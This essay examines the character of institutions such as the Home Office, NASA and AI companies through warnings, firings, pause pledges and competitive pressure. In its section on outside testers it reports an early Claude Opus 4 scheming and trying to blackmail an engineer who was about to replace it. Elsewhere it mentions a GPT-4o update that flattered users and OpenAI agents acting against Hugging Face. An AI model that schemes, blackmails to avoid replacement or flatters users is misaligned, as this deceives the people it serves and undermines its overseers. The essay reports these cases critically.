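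In the *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (2020), written for the government, Wendy Williams concluded that the harm had been foreseeable and avoidable, and that officials and ministers had failed to heed warnings from inside and outside the department. Kidd quotes her findings of "institutional ignorance and thoughtlessness" and a defensive culture that often "defends, deflects and dismisses criticism". He reads her as attributing vices to the Home Office itself, including dogmatism and closed-mindedness. Kidd also mentions that the department had called its 2006 immigration strategy *Fair, Effective, Transparent and Trusted*, so announcing good values had done little to prevent the harm.

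Part of the trouble was probably that so many of the warnings arrived as single cases. A caseworker saw a pensioner without papers as someone who had failed to prove a claim. Even a hundred such cases will look like weak applications unless someone has the job of asking whether the rule is wrong.

Resistance to contrary views is better evidence of arrogance than thoughtlessness about people's history, which is closer to carelessness. What the department did after Williams had shown that it was wrong is also better evidence. The government accepted all 30 of her recommendations in 2020, but in January 2023 a new home secretary dropped three of them. One called for a commissioner to speak up for migrants, and another called for a review of whether to give the independent inspector of immigration more power. Both would have helped the department hear about future mistakes, and the High Court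 ruled in 2024 that dropping them was unlawful.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. NASA's engineers could not tell from the launch film how much damage it had done, so they tried three times to get military pictures of the wing in orbit, but never got them. The damaged wing failed as Columbia returned on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

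According to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the chair of the team managing the mission asked other managers whether anybody had a formal requirement for the pictures. None of them named one, and she cancelled the request. The engineers then needed the pictures to show that the damage was serious enough to justify taking them. The board noted that they had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when engineers normally have to prove that it is safe. It wrote that managers "displayed no interest in understanding a problem and its implications".

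One engineer, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". It cited the posters around NASA that told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

NASA had some reason for confidence, because foam had hit earlier shuttles and they had all come home. But the computer model that engineers used to estimate the damage had been tested only against far smaller pieces, so past success was a poor guide to this strike. Some managers also thought that nothing could be done for the crew if the damage was serious, but they had not asked their own engineers whether that was true. After the accident, NASA found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

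The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced NASA's view of itself as a "perfect place" to the Moon landings. It borrowed the phrase from the policy scholar Garry Brewer, who thought that people who believe their organization is perfect lose curiosity about the outside world. After Challenger and several critical reviews, NASA had less excuse than most organizations for believing this.

### A checklist for warnings

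The two cases suggest five things to find out about any organization that handles serious risks.

| Question | Home Office | NASA during Columbia's flight |
|---|---|---|
| Who may raise a warning? | Anyone could, and insiders and outsiders did | Engineers could, but some were afraid to go over a manager's head |
| Where does it go? | Often to staff who dealt with one case at a time | Through managers, one of whom cancelled the request |
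| Who must answer it? | Nobody had to answer for the pattern | Nobody, unless an engineer could show a formal requirement |
| What happens to the person? | People without papers could lose a job or a home | No open punishment, but Rocha still kept quiet |
| Does anyone seek outside expertise? | The department resisted contrary views | Managers turned down military pictures |

An organization can look good on this checklist and still do badly in practice, as NASA's posters show, so the answers are more useful when they are based on what happened to actual warnings.

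On paper, AI companies do fairly well on the first two questions. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let employees report breaches anonymously. OpenAI has published its policy on how staff may raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 that none of the other six companies it assessed had published their equivalent policies in full.

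In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their angry or impulsive ideas. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In a public explanation, OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Its managers had gone ahead despite this warning because the numerical tests looked good and users who tried the model liked it.

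The testers were free to speak and the people in charge heard them, but nobody had to resolve their doubts before the launch. This resembles inferential inertia, except that it came from a preference for numbers rather than a prejudice against people. It is weak evidence of arrogance, because trusting a large trial over a few people's impressions is often sensible. OpenAI also said that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when the numbers were good, and it volunteered the most embarrassing detail, which outsiders might never have discovered.

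### The price of speaking

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention the agreement itself, as the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox. People who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused although he expected it to cost about 85% of his family's wealth.

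Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. Piper then published company documents that contained the threat and his signature. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. It also said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

These terms went further than protecting secrets requires, because a ban on criticism also covers opinions based entirely on public facts. Companies fairly often offer departing staff extra money for a promise not to criticize them, and Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included one. Threatening to take away pay that people have already earned is much less common. The terms silenced some of the people who knew most about OpenAI's mistakes, and they are the clearest sign of arrogance in the company's record.

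Even so, they may not reveal a lasting trait. Lawyers may have drafted them to prevent bad publicity without thinking about safety, and OpenAI gave them up quickly, though only after the press exposed them. That shows the company was sensitive to embarrassment, but not how it would have treated an employee who objected in private.

The dismissals of October 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety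 researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Korbak said the company told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

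These facts fit both accounts. An AI company has real secrets, including security weaknesses that an attacker could use, and inviting an evaluator in does not entitle every employee to send it anything. The company may also have good legal reasons not to discuss what a former employee did. But a company could also use a rule about sensitive information to discourage frank conversations with outsiders. To tell which happened, one would need to know what the three shared, and whether OpenAI had overlooked similar sharing by people whose news was more welcome.

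In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for what it called leaking. He said he had sent three outside researchers a planning document on safety, after removing anything sensitive, and that the company had also been angry about a memo on weak security he had sent to its board. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of the concerns he raised. The two cases could reflect a habit of punishing unwelcome contact with outsiders, but they could also reflect consistent enforcement of a strict secrecy rule.

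The dismissals can discourage warnings whichever account is true. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers fear a "chilling" effect on other employees. If staff don't know exactly what the three did wrong, they can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, and the cautious choice is to say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling staff, in general terms, what is not allowed. If it knows about the effect and doesn't tell them, Fricker could call that a lapse in practice even if the firings were fair. Legal protection for whistleblowers would not fully solve the problem, because much of what an evaluator needs to hear is too ordinary to count as whistleblowing.

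### Outside testers

Inviting outsiders to look for faults is some evidence that a company isn't arrogant. The strength of that evidence depends on what the outsiders are allowed to see and how the company responds to what they find. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its tests of a new model, Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had found that an early version schemed so often that Apollo advised against using it even inside the company. Anthropic included this advice in the report, changed the model, and released it after concluding that the problem was largely fixed. The report also said that, in a fictional scenario, the model usually tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

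On Tanesini's account, an arrogant company would take such findings as an insult and would hardly want to publish them. Publishing them can also earn a company credit for candour, and the company still makes the final judgement, as Anthropic did when it decided that its changes were good enough. But Anthropic did make changes in response to an outsider's findings, which neither the Home Office nor NASA did in time.

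OpenAI's record with outside testers is mixed. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, while GPT-4's testers had months. Short deadlines suggest that a company doesn't expect to learn much from its testers, but they could equally come from haste. A legitimate need for secrecy could explain why OpenAI withheld some material from the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, but not why it gave them only six days. But OpenAI did let those researchers publish findings that embarrassed it. Chan reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed urged it to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

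Companies also choose which kinds of outsiders to listen to. METR and Apollo know AI models very well, but they come from the same small field as the companies' own researchers and may share their blind spots. Someone who has run a nuclear plant might ask different questions. Robinson says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with that kind of practical experience.

A company can be right to overrule its critics, since its engineers know their own systems best and outsiders raise many false alarms. It earns this confidence if it writes down its predictions and they prove correct, including when outsiders disagreed. If Dunmore had rejected 40 outside warnings over three years and only one had been right, its managers could reasonably be slow to act on the next, provided the one mistake had been minor and someone still read the warnings.

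That record would also have to cover the kind of risk in question. OpenAI has years of experience judging how people will use a chatbot, and it may well know more about that than its critics. It has been watching large groups of agents for a much shorter time, and it was slow to work out what its own agents had done to Hugging Face.

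## How money and growth change a company's character

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not want a profit-seeking company to control advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over worries about safety. Both companies still describe their aims much as they did when they were founded. They have grown from small groups of researchers into some of the most valuable companies in the world, and many critics think their characters have changed.

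Growth can change a company's character even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose Dunmore began with 75 employees, 60 of whom had joined mainly to make AI safe, and doubled in size every year for three years. Each year, 40% of the recruits joined for safety and the rest for the pay or the interesting work. The share of employees who had joined for safety fell from 80% to 60% after one year, 50% after two and 45% after three. The newcomers may be as decent as the founders, and the mission statement is the same. But anyone who proposes delaying a launch now has to persuade colleagues who mostly came for other reasons.

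### Epistemic corruption

In *Epistemic Corruption and Political Institutions*, Kidd describes how an institution can become worse at finding out and telling the truth. Epistemic corruption, which need not involve bribery, occurs when conditions, events or processes damage a person's character, or an institution's ethos, in ways that tend to encourage epistemic vices such as dogmatism and untruthfulness. A single act can occasionally corrupt an institution, but Kidd thinks the process is usually slow and that other forces counteract it.

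An institution's motives and performance can both decay. Suppose Dunmore triples its launches but not its testing staff. Its performance decays because it tests each model less thoroughly, even though it still wants to know whether the models are safe. Its motives decay if managers come to want test results mainly to reassure customers. Hiring more testers would make the tests thorough again, but managers who want only reassurance would use the extra staff to get more of it. Poor performance can also spoil motives, since testers whose reports always arrive too late to matter may eventually stop caring whether the reports are accurate.

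Kidd distinguishes five ways this happens. An institution may acquire a new vice, or a dormant one may become active. An active vice may spread to more departments, become harder to remove, or grow stronger. At Dunmore, a habit of playing down faults might spread from the sales staff to the researchers who write safety reports. It would become harder to remove once the researchers' bonuses depended on sales.

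Kidd lists silencing critics and penalizing honesty among the causes of institutional vice, and OpenAI's old exit agreements did both. An institution can also promote people who show a vice, or give the vice a flattering name. When critics called the British prime minister Tony Blair arrogant for centralizing power, he replied that he had "a sense of direction". A hasty AI company might similarly call its haste a sense of urgency. Blair's government also became known for spin. An institution that can cover its failures with good publicity may stop trying to do well and concentrate on looking good. This temptation increases as an AI company grows, because investors and journalists start reading its safety reports.

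The concept of corruption is very broad, since anything that makes a vice more likely counts as a cause. By that standard, growth would corrupt nearly every company, so the concept doesn't explain why some large companies are more honest than others. Calling a company corrupted also implies that it was once better. Some critics of OpenAI and Anthropic think the companies were good and went bad, while others think their early promises were always marketing.

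### Money and the work it pays for

Moore's *Corporate character* explains why even a good organization is vulnerable to this kind of decline. It builds on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between practices and institutions. A practice is a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as farming, architecture or science. Its participants can gain internal goods, such as the satisfaction of doing a difficult job well. External goods, such as money, power and status, can come from almost any activity. An institution houses the practice and supplies the external goods it needs. A laboratory, for example, has to pay its chemists.

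No practice lasts long without an institution, and institutions need money. But an institution may come to pursue money and status at the expense of the practice. Moore thinks this could eventually destroy a company, because the company depends on the work it is damaging. On his view, a company of good character seeks profit and reputation only as far as it needs them to sustain and develop the work.

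This limit is hard to apply to frontier AI companies. A string quartet can work out roughly what it needs to live on, but a company that wants to build the most advanced AI models and do safety research on them needs billions of dollars now and more for the next generation. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. Almost any sum can look necessary for the work, so we learn more about a company's character from what it does when money and the work conflict than from how much it raises.

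MacIntyre thought that modern capitalist companies already put money first and organized much of their work in ways that exclude real practices. Moore replies that every surviving business must contain some remnant of a practice, or it would have destroyed itself. That is plausible for work that customers can judge. If an AI company's engineers stopped caring about their craft, the company would soon have models that nobody wanted. But customers can't easily see how carefully the company has studied rare dangers, so its safety research could decay for years while sales rose.

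Moore also helps explain how a company's stated values can stay the same while its character changes. Management writers use "values" to mean both moral principles and recipes for success. One study that Moore cites lists 3M's core values, which included absolute integrity and a rule against killing new product ideas. A company with such a list can gradually give more weight to new products and less to integrity without changing the list.

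Moore adapts an old classification of individual character to describe four types of company. A virtuous company wants to do right and does it. A self-controlled company generally does right but does not truly have the virtues. A weak-willed company understands what is good but sometimes acts against it. A vicious company sincerely believes that its excessive pursuit of money or status is good.

Moore's example of a partly weak-willed company is Dow Corning, an American manufacturer that had ethics codes and held ethics seminars worldwide. In the early 1990s it insisted that its silicone breast implants were safe, although nobody had studied their effects systematically. Later research found no significant causal link between the implants and the main disease that critics had blamed on them. Moore still faults the company, because a firm that excelled at its work would have gathered the evidence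 before selling the implants.

### What an AI company is for

Whether a company pursues money too much depends partly on what it ought to pursue. Collins argues that it ought to pursue the human good that its kind of business serves. For much of Western history, states similarly granted companies legal personhood only if they served a social purpose. Britain and the United States ended this requirement in the nineteenth century.

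Collins argues that a self-chosen purpose is circular as a guide. Collins also objects that if a company's conduct determines its purpose, nobody can criticize the company for falling short of it. This second objection works better against a purpose we infer from conduct than against a written one, because a company can plainly fall short of its mission statement, although it can also rewrite that statement.

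Collins argues that people can't choose which traits are virtues, even though we respect their own plans for their lives. A man who has devoted his life to fraud is dishonest however well fraud fits his plans. Requiring every company to have some social purpose isn't enough either, because a company could meet that requirement and still do almost anything.

Collins's view also explains why people feel betrayed when a company takes up a new purpose. The goods that make a human life go well can't simply replace each other. A school that became a casino would still serve a human good, play, but that would not make up for the lost teaching. ArcaMax reported that Elon Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, expecting it to remain a nonprofit that created safe AI for public benefit, and later sued it. Musk owns a competitor, so his lawsuit is poor evidence about OpenAI's character. His companies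 have entered a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms, although he earlier joined others in arguing against "new tools for killing people".

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

AI companies describe the good they serve in very broad terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI "should be a force for human progress, not peril" (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025). The CBS News headline *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"* (2026) quotes a similar phrase from the company's plans to sell shares. Almost any product that people want could fit these descriptions, so they rule out very little.

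A narrower account of an AI company's purpose changes which traits count as vices. If its chatbot is meant to give people knowledge, a tendency to flatter them is a vice even when they enjoy it. If the chatbot is meant for play or companionship, some flattery may be part of the job. If it is meant to support autonomy by helping people carry out their own plans, the company's worst vice might be a tendency to make people dependent on it. And if the company exists mainly to protect people from dangerous AI, haste is among the worst vices it could have, and popularity matters little.

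The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Hitzig had "deep reservations" about the plans and about ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users. In an essay for The New York Times, Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but feared that later ones would not, because the company would have a strong incentive to override its own rules. On Collins's view, selling advertisements need not be a vice, since they can pay for free access to knowledge, but a tendency to keep people talking for the advertisers' benefit would be.

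The proposal works less well for recklessness. A company might serve knowledge very well while exposing bystanders to serious risk, and we would call it reckless whatever good it served. Collins could reply that a catastrophe would destroy every human good, including knowledge. But a disposition to risk an attack on one hospital's computers still seems to be a vice, even though such an attack would have little to do with how well the company served knowledge.

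### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to work for humanity's benefit without needing to make a financial return. In 2019, as training models became more expensive, it created a company that could take investment, and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in.

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) describes how OpenAI was governed in 2024. A nonprofit wholly controlled the company. Most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in the company, and their main duty was to ensure safe "AGI", meaning machines at least as smart as people. The directors could also declare that OpenAI had attained AGI, after which outside partners such as Microsoft would have no further right to its technology.

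OpenAI restructured again in October 2025. It removed the cap on returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors but held only about a quarter of its shares.

On Moore's account, taking investment was not corrupt in itself, because the work needed money. Removing OpenAI's profit cap is more worrying, because the cap set how much profit was enough. OpenAI's stated purpose changed much less. Its earlier tax filings described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The filing for 2024 left out "safely", but this is weak evidence of a new purpose because the new wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter.

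In July 2023, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The company publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work, spread over four years. If the company's total then grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total.

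OpenAI may not have given Leike's team even the share of compute it had promised. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to the promised share. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI dissolved the team that week and planned to fold it into the company's broader research.

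OpenAI disbanded another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's mission among staff and the public. A company can close a team without giving up the work, and safety researchers may gain influence by sitting closer to the people who build products. But in a study by Srinivasan and colleagues, having a safety lead helped teams of AI agents more reliably than sharing responsibility did. If the same is true of people, spreading safety researchers across the company could make it less careful.

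Days after Leike left, Salib argued by elimination that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He doubted that safety work had become obsolete, because Leike and Sutskever could then have moved to equally prestigious jobs making AI more capable. Even if the company had honestly come to think the danger was smaller, he thought it was irresponsible to disband the safety team within a year while its own experts remained worried. He also doubted that the warnings had always been hype, since companies with dangerous products usually hide the danger instead of advertising it. Salib suggested that OpenAI was starting to behave like a normal company.

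His argument gives some reason to doubt that the warnings were a marketing trick. He is less convincing when he treats the departures as a single protest. Goldman and Kahn quote Sutskever as saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial".

Salib also overlooks the possibility that OpenAI's leaders kept believing in both the danger and the pledge, but gave the computers to a product whenever one urgently needed them. If safety research loses a tenth of its remaining computing power at each of ten launches, it ends up with about 35% of its original amount, even though nobody decided to abandon the research.

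### Weakness of will, hypocrisy and honest revision

A company is weak-willed if it still thinks a commitment is right but fails to keep it. It is hypocritical if it takes credit for a commitment that it does not really hold. It revises a commitment honestly if it openly changes the commitment because it has learned something that undermines the reasons for it.

Weakness of will can look like an honest change of mind. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that weak-willed people too readily give up resolutions they made to resist temptations they expected. Someone who has resolved to stop drinking may sincerely decide at a party that one glass will do no harm. An AI company that promises to stop if its models become too dangerous already knows that stopping will be expensive, so if it later drops the promise because of the expense, it is not responding to new information.

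| Evidence | Weakness of will | Hypocrisy | Honest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation to keep the commitment | Real, but urgent business keeps interrupting it | Little or none | Real, until the change |
| Private discussions | Regret and excuses | Mostly about how the promise looks | Mostly about what the company has learned |
| Timing of the change | Just before keeping the promise becomes costly | When the promise stops winning credit | Soon after new information arrives |
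| Direction of repeated changes | Nearly always looser | Looser in practice, with the same public claims | Sometimes stricter |
| Conduct afterwards | New promises, which it also breaks | Still takes credit for the old promise | Stops taking credit and keeps to the replacement |

Private discussions would be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. The three can also occur together in one company. Its directors might revise a promise honestly while its marketing staff keep advertising the old one.

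### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards that each level of dangerous capability would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

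Anthropic (2026) publicly gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. Governments had acted slowly. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to provide. For example, the research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

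The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on its models' risks, which outside experts must review in some cases.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison partly undermines the defence, because Odysseus had himself tied to the mast knowing that the Sirens would tempt him. But the board member's point was presumably that a captain who is tied up can't steer round an unexpected rock. An executive also argued that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

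Several facts point to an honest revision. Anthropic had prepared to keep its promises, for instance by building filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons, and it activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. It announced the change itself and admitted that parts of its plan had failed. It also pointed out that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. A hypocritical company would probably have done that and kept taking credit for the promise.

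Other facts fit weakness of will. Anthropic says it knew when it wrote the policy that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. It hoped governments would help by then and has since learned that they were slow, but a cautious planner would have allowed for delay. It kept its commitments where the burden was reasonable and dropped the promise before reaching levels where the burden might have been severe. The timing of an earlier change is more suspicious. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

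Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned about two weeks before the February change. Entrepreneur quotes his letter to colleagues, in which he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", which is close to a definition of weakness of will. But Sharma gave no specific reason for leaving, and he wrote that he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society. According to ArcaMax, he was worried about "a whole series of interconnected crises", not just AI.

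People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant examines an earlier text about such policies that promised "if needed, we will delay". He concedes that the text did not explicitly promise to pause alone, but thinks it would be strange to read the promise as depending on whether rivals also delayed. If Anthropic always meant it that way, it changed less than its critics think, but it also let many people believe it had promised more than it had, which is closer to hypocrisy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi complains that the company now commits to safety only when it is in the lead.

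On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition called the company "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the campaign. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton and R. Jay Wallace, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who has written about how money corrupts institutions. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that people who want AI built as fast as possible also signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks report more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

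Constantin reports that the organizers make three charges against Anthropic: it warns that AI systems which improve themselves could be dangerous but presents them to investors as a core advantage, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories accept that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic for hypocrisy because it presents itself as a safety company. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group critical of the industry, had earlier made a similar charge about the policy change. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her as saying that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing.

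The signatories also accuse Anthropic of "quietly" weakening its pledges. That word hardly fits the February change, which the company explained at length, but it better fits the narrower security standard of May 2025. The charge that Anthropic trades on its reputation for safety has more support. In September 2026 it responded to Coxon's resignation by pointing to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that it also cited its policy on when to slow development. The safeguards are real, but a reader who had missed the February change could easily think the old promise was still in force.

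Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This differs from hypocrisy, because a hypocrite does not believe its own claims. Hendrycks seems to mean what Moore calls a vicious company, which sincerely believes that its excessive pursuit of status or money is good. Anthropic could partly answer this charge by stating in advance what would persuade it that its success was making the world less safe.

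Later revisions of the policy will also be evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions in the 29 months before version 3.0 and four more in the next four and a half months. Frequent changes could come from honest learning, but a long run of changes that only loosened the policy would suggest weakness of will. If Anthropic gives itself a poor grade on its public goals now that it has shareholders to please, and delays a profitable launch to raise that grade, the charge of hypocrisy will be much harder to sustain.

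## Telling a company's character from the pressure of competition

Anthropic gave its rivals' pace as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The four companies have different founders, owners and histories, so it is natural to look for a shared cause, and the obvious one is the race between them.

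The strongest version of this explanation attributes a company's conduct entirely to competition and not at all to its character. Customers and investors favour the most capable models. Testing and safeguards take time, and no company can make its rivals wait. A company that takes much more care than the others will therefore fall behind, lose the money it needs for its next model, and lose its influence. If the managers of any other company took over OpenAI, they would soon be launching models at the same pace. On this view, the fault lies with the competition, and it is a mistake to single out one company as reckless.

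The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped grade the companies for the Future of Life Institute, said that the race had become more extreme and that companies had backed away from earlier safety commitments. Competitive pressure could explain this, but the companies could also all have been a bit reckless to begin with.

### People in a hurry

Philosophers have had much the same argument about individuals. Gilbert Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no such things as character traits of the kind we ordinarily attribute to people. John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), argued more cautiously that people have only narrow traits. Someone may be reliably honest in exams without being honest in general. This challenge, called situationism, relies on experiments in which small changes in circumstances have large effects on behavior.

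In a well-known experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent students at a Princeton seminary to give a talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late.

Harman added that we habitually overlook the situation. In a study by Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967), people read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when they knew the writers had not chosen which side to take, they tended to think that those who wrote in favour of Castro liked him more. A critic may make the same mistake about an AI company by reading a hurried launch as a sign of rashness when its managers had little choice.

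One reply from defenders of character is that the situation did not make everybody act alike. A tenth of the late students stopped, and more than a third of those with time to spare walked past. Differences between the students presumably explain this, although Darley and Batson's questionnaires about religious outlook did not predict who would stop.

Another reply is that a single act is a poor measure of a trait. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. On average, a child's honesty on one test correlated with their honesty on another at only about 0.23. But if every pair of tests correlates at 0.23, the average of 20 tests correlates with the average of another 20 at about 0.86. The psychologist Seymour Epstein defended traits on these grounds. The same arithmetic supports the idea that companies have traits, but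 it also shows that a short record is weak evidence of them. Averages over only three launches would correlate at about 0.47, and a young AI company may have had only three important ones.

Rachana Kamtekar (2004) replied that character shows in how people reason about a situation, not just in whether they perform one typical act. A student who hurried past may have been thinking of the people waiting for the talk. Similarly, two AI companies may both shorten their tests, one after its managers argued about what they would be giving up and the other without anyone raising the matter.

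Unlike the seminary students, who did not choose to be late, AI companies set their own launch dates, choose their investors and lobby over the rules that apply to all of them. Anthropic's founders chose to enter a race they thought dangerous. Part of the pressure on a company may therefore result from its own decisions, and those decisions are evidence about its character.

### Competition as a filter

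Another argument is that competition selects companies instead of changing them. Suppose ten AI companies start out, five careful and five hasty, and none of them ever changes. Each year, a careful company has a 30% chance of dropping out of the race because it launches late, and a hasty one has a 10% chance. After five years, on average, fewer than one careful company and about three hasty ones remain. The hasty share has risen from half to nearly four-fifths only because more of the careful companies dropped out.

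The selection argument conflicts with the claim that any company would act the same way, though people often confuse the two. Selection can favour hasty companies only if some companies are hastier than others and stay that way. The argument therefore explains how vice becomes common in an industry, and it depends on companies being able to have lasting traits.

Volkswagen seems to support the argument. When it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it admitted that its engineers had realized in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet American pollution limits and sell well. They wrote software that detected official tests and cut emissions only during them. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and in the first half of 2015 it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. The deception became public that September and has cost the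 company more than €30 billion, yet Volkswagen outsold every rival again in 2016.

Other carmakers faced the same limits and wanted the same customers. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Mazda delayed selling its diesel in America because it was not satisfied with how the car would perform under the rules. Pressure alone can't explain why Volkswagen cheated and BMW and Mazda did not. But Volkswagen was not unique. Daimler agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had cheated on diesel emissions, and Fiat Chrysler's American business pleaded guilty over its own diesels in 2022.

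Boeing acted under pressure from a single rival. Airbus began offering a more efficient version of its A320 in December 2010, and the following July American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing gave up the idea of designing a new airliner and committed to updating the 737 instead. The result was the 737 MAX. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a strong reason to play down the plane's new features. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

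Airbus faced similar pressure from Boeing without a similar disaster, but its task was easier. The A320 stands higher off the ground than the 737, so larger engines fit under its wings with less effect on how it flies. Any comparison of the two companies' characters therefore has to allow somewhat for the difference between their aircraft.

The market punished Boeing, which has delivered fewer airliners than Airbus every year since 2019, but Boeing survived because Airbus could not build enough aircraft for everyone. Competition weeds out companies slowly and unreliably when there are only two sellers, and only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Anthropic has also grown rich while getting better safety ratings than its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition strongly favours careless companies.

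### What pressure alone would predict

If competitive pressure fully explains how companies behave, companies under similar pressure should behave alike, and a company's behavior should change when the pressure on it changes. Suppose Dunmore has a rival, Calder, of about the same size and wealth. The table shows how many weeks each spends testing a new model.

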